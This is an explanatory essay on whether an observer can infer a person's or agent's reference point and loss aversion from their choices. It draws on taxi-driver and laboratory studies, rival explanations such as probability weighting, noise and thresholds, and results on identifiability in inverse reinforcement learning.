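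The effect of extra earnings on a driver's decision to stop work depended strongly on when the money came. After 8.5 hours of work, a driver had a 13.2% chance of ending the shift. Earning 10% more over the day, about $26, raised this chance by 3% in relative terms, to about 13.6%. The relative increase was about 10% if the extra money came in the eighth hour, but there was little or no increase if it came in the first four hours.

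Thakral and Tô explain this with a rule like the one above, except that the reference point moves toward the driver's updated forecast of the day's earnings instead of the latest reward. They estimate that the reference point adjusts to about 40% of an unexpected change in earnings within one hour and about 90% within four. In the data, the effect of older earnings declines gradually, whereas it would drop suddenly if the reference point copied the forecast from one period earlier.

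The speed of adaptation also affects how we should interpret experiments with windfalls. Thakral and Tô point out that if drivers receive unexpected cash in the morning and don't stop any earlier, their reference point may have risen to include the cash by the afternoon. This could also explain why the Lyft drivers didn't respond, if enough time passed between the windfall and the decision to stop.

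Petterson (2024), in *Estimation of a Latent Reference Point*, used the same taxi records but let the data determine more of the rule. He treated the reference point as a hidden variable that can move up or down after each trip, and estimated how likely each move is. For one randomly chosen driver, a simulated extra $25 after eight hours of work raised the reference point by about $31 at first and by about $20 in the longer run. A $25 shortfall had almost no immediate effect. The shortfall had to be about $52 to lower the reference point as much as the extra $25 raised it.

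*Reference Point Adaptation* likewise reports, from questionnaires about share prices, that people's reference points moved significantly more after a gain than after a loss of the same size. If κ is 0.2 after gains and 0.1 after losses, then after ten steps the reference point has yet to adjust to 11% of an increase but 35% of a decrease, so an observer has longer to notice that rewards have fallen. With these rates, if rewards are equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below their average, the reference point settles on average ⅓ above the average reward. Someone who equated the two would therefore place the reference point too low, even after the agent had fully adapted.

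Both taxi studies assume a starting value for the reference point in each shift. Thakral and Tô set it to the driver's expected earnings for the day, and Petterson sets it to the driver's average income per shift. The evidence that drivers adapt is strong, especially given the size of the dataset, but it concerns how the reference point moves, not where it would be without an assumed starting value.

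### People who weigh gains more than losses

So far we have assumed that λ is above 1. Some people, whom economists call gain-seeking, seem to have a λ below 1, so a gain weighs more for them than a loss of the same size. With a fixed reference point, their V is upside down, and the gamble is most attractive to them when the sure amount is at the reference point. If half of a population has λ = 1.5 and the other half has λ = 0.5, the gamble's average advantage is exactly 0.5 at every Δ, as it is for an expected-return agent. The reference point therefore can't be seen in the average, though it is easy to see in either half.

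A mixture like this may explain why experiments on expectations have disagreed. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, changed what people expected to earn and found that their effort changed as the theory predicts. Several later experiments found weaker effects, none at all, or the opposite. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, say that all of these experiments assumed everyone is loss-averse. In their own experiment, they therefore measured each person's attitude to losses before changing that person's expectations.

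In their first experiment, 500 people at the University of California, San Diego decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as $0.20 a line, and others depended on a coin flip, such as $0.10 or $0.30. With η = 1, each additional line at a risky rate is worth its average pay minus ¼(λ − 1) times the difference between the two possible rates. For someone with λ = 3, the coin flip between $0.10 and $0.30 is as attractive as a certain $0.10. Someone with λ = 0.5 values it like a certain $0.225 and works more than at a certain $0.20.

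The average estimate of λ was 1.65, but 29% of the 453 people with usable data were estimated to be gain-seeking. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. Only 39% of people were significantly loss-averse and 11% significantly gain-seeking, while the other half could have been either.

Everyone then chose how much to work under two further pay schemes. Both gave a 50% chance of being paid $0.20 a line. Otherwise, people received either a fixed $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The chance of the $20 was 5% in the low condition and 45% in the high condition. An ordinary agent should do the same amount in both, since the fixed payments don't depend on work. Someone with λ = 2 who expects $20 will feel a loss if the piece rate brings in less, so they should work harder in the high condition, where another line is worth an expected $0.14, compared with $0.06 in the low condition.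 Someone with λ = 0.5 should work less in the high condition, because another line is worth an expected $0.08 there and $0.12 in the low condition.

On average, people did about 26% more work in the high condition. The effect grew by about 10 percentage points for each unit of λ (standard error 3). These results partly support the theory, but gain-seeking people also worked slightly more in the high condition, whereas the theory predicts that they would work less.

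The second experiment used objects instead of work, with 1,024 participants in Bonn. Campos-Mercade and colleagues gave each person one object from a pair, such as a picnic mat and a thermos, and asked how much they liked and wanted each. They treated a strong preference for the object a person happened to receive as a sign of loss aversion, and classified 24% of people as gain-seeking. Each person then received an object from a different pair and could keep it or exchange it. The choice was final in the low condition, but in the high condition there was a 50% chance that the experimenter would exchange the object anyway.

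A loss-averse person in the high condition can't count on keeping the object and can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing to the exchange, so they should be more willing to exchange than in the low condition. A gain-seeking person should be less willing. The average effect of the high condition was 0 percentage points (standard error 3), which an experimenter who assumed that everyone was loss-averse would have counted as evidence against the theory. But the effect rose by 22 percentage points for each unit of λ (standard error 5), with the fitted line running from about −23 points at λ = 0.5 to +21 at λ = 2.5. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) reported an earlier version of this experiment and its replication in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*.

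The reversal is strong evidence that expectations matter, because people's statements about one pair of objects predicted how they would respond to uncertainty about another. The evidence for the values of λ is weaker, because the fitted effect changes sign at about 1.5, not at 1 as the theory predicts, and the estimated spread of λ depends heavily on an assumption about when people rate two objects as equal.

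An observer also can't safely measure λ in one setting and use it in another. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had the people in the first experiment choose between lotteries too. The λ from these choices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the λ from the work decisions and did not predict how people responded to the two pay schemes.

### What an observer must know first

An observer has to know whether the reference point responds to expectations, to past rewards or to neither before inferring an offset from any of these agents. An experimenter could find out by announcing a shift to some participants well in advance. If the reference point follows expectations, the announcement should remove the shift's effect before anyone receives a payment. If it follows past rewards, the effect should fade only as the payments arrive. If it is fixed, the effect should persist whether or not participants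 heard the announcement.

For an agent that adapts to past rewards, the observer also needs its starting reference point, its speed of adaptation and its history of rewards. Suppose we know that the reference point started at a reward of zero and that κ = 0.2, but the observer writes every reward with an unknown offset c added. The agent receives one reward, written as 10, and the observer then finds the reference point at 6. On the observer's scale the reference point began at c, so

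c + 0.2(10 − c) = 6,

which gives c = 5. A reward written as 5 is the agent's zero.

After ten such rewards, the reference point is at 9.46 and the same calculation is far more sensitive to error. An error of 0.1 in locating the reference point changes the inferred offset by 0.93. Assuming the wrong speed causes a larger error. If κ is really 0.25 and the observer assumes 0.2, the inferred offset is 5.3 after one reward and 7.4 after ten. If the observer doesn't know the starting point, even perfect measurements would fit any offset.

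## Other explanations that produce the same choices

An agent may refuse a good gamble because it misjudged the odds, owes somebody money, or is choosing carelessly, even if its gain-loss function has no kink. An observer who mistakes one of these causes for loss aversion may report a zero point that doesn't exist or put a real one in the wrong place.

A choice between a sure Δ and an even chance of Δ + 2 or Δ − 1 can separate many of these explanations. For an agent with λ = 3 and a fixed reference point ρ, the gamble's advantage over the sure amount forms a V as Δ varies, with its lowest point at Δ = ρ, and the agent refuses the gamble when Δ is within 0.5 of ρ. The other explanations produce a distorted version of this pattern or match part of it.

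### Probability weighting

Suppose the agent gives a 50% chance of a gain a decision weight of 0.42 and a 50% chance of a loss a weight of 0.45, which is roughly what Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply. Let ρ = 0. If the sure amount is between 0 and 1, the gamble's advantage is

0.42(Δ + 2) − 0.45 × 3(1 − Δ) − Δ = 0.77Δ − 0.51,

and if it is between −2 and 0, the advantage is −1.23Δ − 0.51. The agent now refuses from about −0.41 to 0.66. An observer who took the midpoint would place the reference point 0.12 too high and estimate λ as 3.2. The two arms still meet at 0, however, so the lowest point of the V stays at the reference point. An observer who can find that point from a noisy agent's choices doesn't need to know the weights.

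Probability weighting can also produce refusals without any loss aversion. An agent with λ = 1 and the same weights, offered a less generous gamble (an even chance of Δ + 1.2 or Δ − 1), accepts when Δ is below about 0.42 and refuses at every higher level. Someone who tried only a few levels around zero might mistake these refusals for loss aversion. Testing higher levels would distinguish the two explanations, because a loss-averse agent that uses the stated probabilities would start to accept again once Δ was high enough.

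Gambles that don't mix gains with losses separate the two explanations. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) points out that λ cancels out of choices where every outcome is a loss and never enters choices where every outcome is a gain. Far above its reference point, an agent with these weights is indifferent to a 50-50 gamble when the possible win is 1.38 times the possible loss (0.58/0.42). Far below it, the ratio is 0.82 (0.45/0.55). An experimenter can therefore measure both weights first and then use mixed gambles to find λ and ρ.

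### Curved utility

An agent may also refuse the gamble because money matters less to it the more it has. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its wealth W, which includes Δ. It accepts the gamble if (W + 2)(W − 1) > W², which is true whenever W is above 2, so there is only one switching point. The same holds for any smooth utility whose risk aversion falls steadily as wealth rises, because an agent that accepts the gamble at one level of wealth will accept it at every higher level.

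A utility function with a short, sharp bend is harder to rule out. Suppose its slope falls evenly from 3 to 1 as the outcome rises from −0.1 to 0.1. At Δ = 0 the gamble's advantage is −0.45, close to the −0.5 of an agent with a true kink. Much smaller stakes could distinguish the two agents. If the gamble is an even chance of gaining 0.04 or losing 0.02, the agent with the smooth bend accepts at every level, while the agent with the kink still refuses within 0.01 of its reference point. In practice, noise would probably hide such small differences.

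As with the taxi drivers' targets, trying to move the reference point is more practical, because a dip that shifts with a displayed goal can't come from a fixed bend in the utility of money.

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, note that a single choice can't separate loss aversion from curvature. They asked each person up to 20 questions, some with only gains, some with only losses and some with both, and chose each question based on the earlier answers. They used only even odds to limit the effect of probability weighting. In the example above, even odds reduced that effect to a small error.

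### Real thresholds

The kink sometimes comes from the agent's circumstances rather than from loss aversion. Suppose an agent owes 10 tonight and pays a late fee of 2 for every 1 it falls short, so each unit of money is worth 3 to it below 10 and 1 above. If the agent maximizes the money it has left, it will refuse the gamble when Δ is between 9.5 and 10.5, just like a loss-averse agent with λ = 3 and a reference point of 10.

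A qualifying score produces a jump instead. Suppose an agent that otherwise maximizes its average score gets a prize worth 2 if it scores at least 10. When Δ is between 10 and 11, the agent refuses the gamble because it could lose the prize, which the sure amount guarantees. An observer who knew only that the agent's choice switches at 10 and 11 would infer a reference point of 10.5 and, again, λ = 3.

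| Gamble's advantage when Δ is | Loss-averse, ρ = 10, λ = 3 | Late fee below 10 | Prize at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| From 8 to 10 | Falls from 1.5 to −0.5 | Falls from 1.5 to −0.5 | 1.5 |
| From 10 to 11 | Rises from −0.5 to 0.5 | Rises from −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Above 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter could detect the prize from a noisy agent's choices at many levels, because its advantage jumps at 10 and is equally large far above and far below 10. The late fee is a more serious problem because no common shift or change of stakes can distinguish it from loss aversion. The experimenter has to change the consequences, for instance by paying the agent after the debt is settled or by persuading the lender to waive the fee, and check whether the dip disappears, which would show that it came from the fee.

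Chapman and colleagues faced a real threshold in their own surveys. They paid people in points worth about a tenth of a cent each, which people could exchange only in certain amounts, such as 30,000 points for a $25 gift card or 55,000 for a $50 one. Suppose someone has 45,000 points, plans to cash in right away and doesn't care about leftover points. An even chance of winning 10,000 points or losing 12,000 could raise this person's gift card from $25 to $50 but could not lower it, so accepting it would not be evidence about the person's attitude to losses.

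They therefore checked whether people's apparent attitudes to losses depended on how many points they started with or how far they were from the next threshold. They found no difference, and people with 55,000 to 100,000 points, who were especially likely to treat points as cash, gave very similar results. This is decent evidence that the thresholds didn't matter much. The same check would help anyone looking for a reference point, because a kink in the consequences should fall at a different gain or loss when people start from a different balance.

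### Choice noise

More noise flattens the V but doesn't move its lowest point. If the noise becomes five times as large, the acceptance rate of an agent with λ = 3 changes from 93% to 62% far below the reference point, from 31% to 46% at it, and from 69% to 54% far above it. If the agent also feels every gain and loss five times as strongly, the original rates return. An observer can therefore infer only the ratio of felt value to noise from the agent's choices, but can still find ρ from the lowest point of the V.

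Noise that differs between gains and losses distorts the estimate of λ more. If the noise is three times as large when all outcomes are losses, the agent accepts 69% of the time on both sides, and an observer who compared only the two sides would conclude that λ = 1. The estimate of the reference point is again less affected, because the V comes to a sharp point. Even if noise grew with the payoffs, the lowest acceptance rate would stay at ρ unless the noise grew more than sevenfold for each unit of Δ.

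Smooth utility functions are more vulnerable. With exponential utility, raising every payoff by Δ multiplies the utility difference between two options by e^(−aΔ), where a is the agent's risk aversion. If the amount of noise is fixed, the agent's choices become more random as Δ rises, fastest for the most risk-averse agents. Suppose two agents with utility (1 − e^(−ax))/a and standard normal noise choose between a sure Δ and an even chance of Δ + 1 or Δ − 1. At Δ = 0, the agent with a = 1 picks the sure amount 71% of the time and the agent with a = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. At Δ = 3, they pick it 51% and 52% of the time, so the more risk-averse agent appears slightly less risk-averse.

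Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that a large enough common shift produces such a reversal for any two agents with exponential utility, however much their noise differs. Reversals still occur when the noise depends on the options, provided that it varies continuously. They consider this a fault in the models, and an experiment they cite found that more risk-averse people choose safer options more often. As noted earlier, fixed noise could make an offset visible even when utility is exponential, but that method now looks unreliable because it depends on the same feature that they consider a fault.

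Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a reference point has moved between two tests. Researchers often measure the same preference both by asking people to choose between a safe and a risky option and by asking what each option is worth to them. The share of people who favor the safe option may differ a lot between the two. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) derives which pairs of shares can occur when preferences are stable but noisy and vary between people. Even under the paper's strongest assumptions about noise and variation, stable preferences can produce half of all conceivable pairs. So if a dip appears in people's choices but not in their stated values, the reference point hasn't necessarily moved. Having the same people do both tasks helps, but the paper's method for such data also assumes a particular distribution of preferences and noise.

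### People with different reference points

Averaging over people also blurs the dip. Suppose everyone has λ = 3 and no noise, but their reference points are spread evenly from 8 to 12. Each person refuses within 0.5 of their reference point, so exactly a quarter of them refuse at any Δ between 8.5 and 11.5. The average has a wide, shallow dip with a flat bottom and no single lowest point. If half of them instead have a reference point of 8 and the other half 12, the average has two dips, and nobody has a reference point at the midpoint of 10.

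An observer who treated the evenly spread group as one person would probably conclude that this person was very noisy and only mildly loss-averse. The observer could discover the mistake by watching the same people choose repeatedly, because each person would be perfectly consistent. Yet 286 of the 607 estimates of λ that Brown and colleagues collected came from fitting a single λ to the pooled choices of all participants.

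### How common loss aversion is

If an agent isn't loss-averse, there is no dip to find. The usual argument for assuming loss aversion is that researchers have measured it so often. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper just mentioned, combines estimates from 150 articles from 1992 to 2017. It puts the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

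This is strong evidence about what researchers find with their usual methods, but weaker evidence about people in general, because about half the studies drew on university populations. The 2021 version also shows that researchers assumed a reference point of zero for 75.5% of the estimates, so those estimates can't be independent evidence for a zero.

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, conclude from their review that losses, on balance, have no more impact than gains. Gal's doubts began with a well-known experiment in which people who have just received a mug value it more than people who haven't. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal ran a version of it in 2003 and got the usual result, but noticed that most participants didn't care much about the mugs and began to suspect that they kept them mainly out of inertia.

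Inertia could also make people refuse gambles. Suppose an agent maximizes its average payoff, but switches from the option it already has only if the other option's average payoff is more than 0.6 higher. Our gamble's advantage over the sure amount is always 0.5, so the agent keeps whichever of the two it starts with at every Δ. Its choices show no dip, and an experimenter can reverse them by changing what the agent starts with.

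The way researchers present gambles also affects whether people appear loss-averse. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, describes five studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants. The two researchers reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with the original design, but found none for small amounts when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

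Chapman and colleagues provide the most direct challenge. They surveyed 3,000 people across three representative samples of the US population and classified about half of them as loss-tolerant, or gain-seeking. In one survey, 60% preferred an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 to getting nothing, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists predicted the students' answers well, at 31%, but expected only 30% of the general population to take the gamble.

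Noise alone can't explain this result. In the usual models of noise, people choose the option they like less in under half of cases, so if 60% accept a gamble that loses money on average, some of them must prefer it. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain it either, because only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although that gamble pays more on average. A reference point at or above $15 would have encouraged gambling in both choices, because no outcome in either would have counted as a gain. The classifications were also fairly stable, since 71% of the people who seemed loss-tolerant in one survey still did about six months later.

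These estimates also assume a reference point of zero, but people received points at the start that they could then lose, so some may not have felt the losses as losses. Chapman and colleagues tried other reference points and still found that about half the population was loss-tolerant. A model in which people treat their losses as limited fitted very poorly. Results differ in other groups. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports from interviews with business owners and managers that 74% had a λ above 1, 30% had one above 3, and loss aversion increased with market experience.

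An observer therefore shouldn't assume that a given person is loss-averse, let alone that their λ is 2. A loss-tolerant person's V is upside down, so the observer should look for a peak as well as a dip. Assuming that λ is above 1 might lead the observer to mistake the edge of a peak for the edge of a dip.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Each test above compares loss aversion with one rival explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem that covers every rival explanation. It states that for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behavior.

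Different zero points can explain the same behavior. If one planner produces the observed behavior from a reward R, a second planner that first subtracts 7 from every reward produces the same behavior from R + 7. A preference for simplicity would favor the first planner, because its description doesn't contain a 7. But if we had written every reward 7 higher, the same preference would favor the other zero.

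Armstrong and Mindermann also show that we can reverse both parts of the explanation. An agent that seeks high values of R behaves exactly like one that seeks low values of −R, and the second description is barely longer than the first. For a loss-averse agent, the reversed explanation has its kink at the same amount of money, because the V is a fact about behavior. Behavior alone doesn't show that the agent is better off above the kink than below it. A helper who chose the wrong explanation would correctly predict everything the agent did but would work against it.

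People still judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such "normative assumptions" would let an observer infer the rest from data. Inferring the zero point requires at least the assumption that people prefer more money to less.

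### When the assumed model is wrong

An observer assumes a behavioral model, a rule for how rewards lead to behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every model of people to be wrong to some extent, since a fully correct one would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore ask which errors are harmless, and call a model robust to an error if an observer who makes that error still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. By one of their standards, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, while a weaker standard requires only that they have the same best policies.

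They prove that a model that assumes the agent always acts optimally is not robust to any error. The usual noisy model still ranks policies correctly if the observer has the wrong noise level σ, but not if anything else is wrong. It meets the weaker standard, getting the best policies right, whenever the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often. With a wrong discount factor, a very broad class of models fails both standards, unless actions have no effect on what comes next.

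An offset doesn't change how an agent that can't end the episode ranks policies, so a model can pass both standards and still get the zero wrong. If we also require the right zero, one of their general results applies. A wrong model can't be robust for a quantity that behavior wouldn't identify even for an observer with the correct model.

The surprise-counting agent from an earlier section is an example. With λ = 3 it refuses our gamble at every Δ, so its behavior contains no information about an offset. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes a fixed reference point and λ = 3, and offers the gamble only at values of Δ from 9.7 to 10.3. Because the agent refuses every time, the observer concludes that ρ is between 9.8 and 10.2. A second observer who tried values around 20 would conclude just as confidently that ρ was close to 20. Both observers' models fit all their data perfectly, even though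 the agent has no fixed zero point.

### What restrictions and varied environments can do

Each of these observers could have discovered the error by trying the other's levels, since a fixed reference point can't be near both 10 and 20. More generally, varied environments are useful once the observer has limited the possible explanations to a small family of planners, because explanations within that family often make different predictions.

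If an agent's value is linear in gains and in losses, its reference point is fixed and its decision weights for even odds are unknown, the model has four unknowns on the money scale: ρ, λ and the two weights. Gambles far above and far below the reference point give the weights, and the two switching points of our gamble then determine λ and ρ. For the agent at the start of this section, the weights of 0.42 and 0.45 and the switching points −0.41 and 0.66 fit only λ = 3 and ρ = 0, apart from rounding. These four values also determine where the agent should switch on another gamble, such as an even chance of Δ + 3 or Δ − 1, so that gamble can test the model.

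According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a wrong model of the agent's behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Researchers have tried to learn the model from data instead of specifying it by hand, but have run into considerable practical difficulties.

However, a more realistic model doesn't always let an observer learn more. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which can make them change their minds as time passes. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for a reward of −16, and then receive a reward of 30 for having exercised. With k = 1,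 the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of hyperbolic discounters is generally not enough to identify the best policy, even for an observer who has the right model. Similarly, replacing a loss-averse agent's fixed reference point with one that follows expectations may describe people better, but the agent's choices then no longer depend on the offset.
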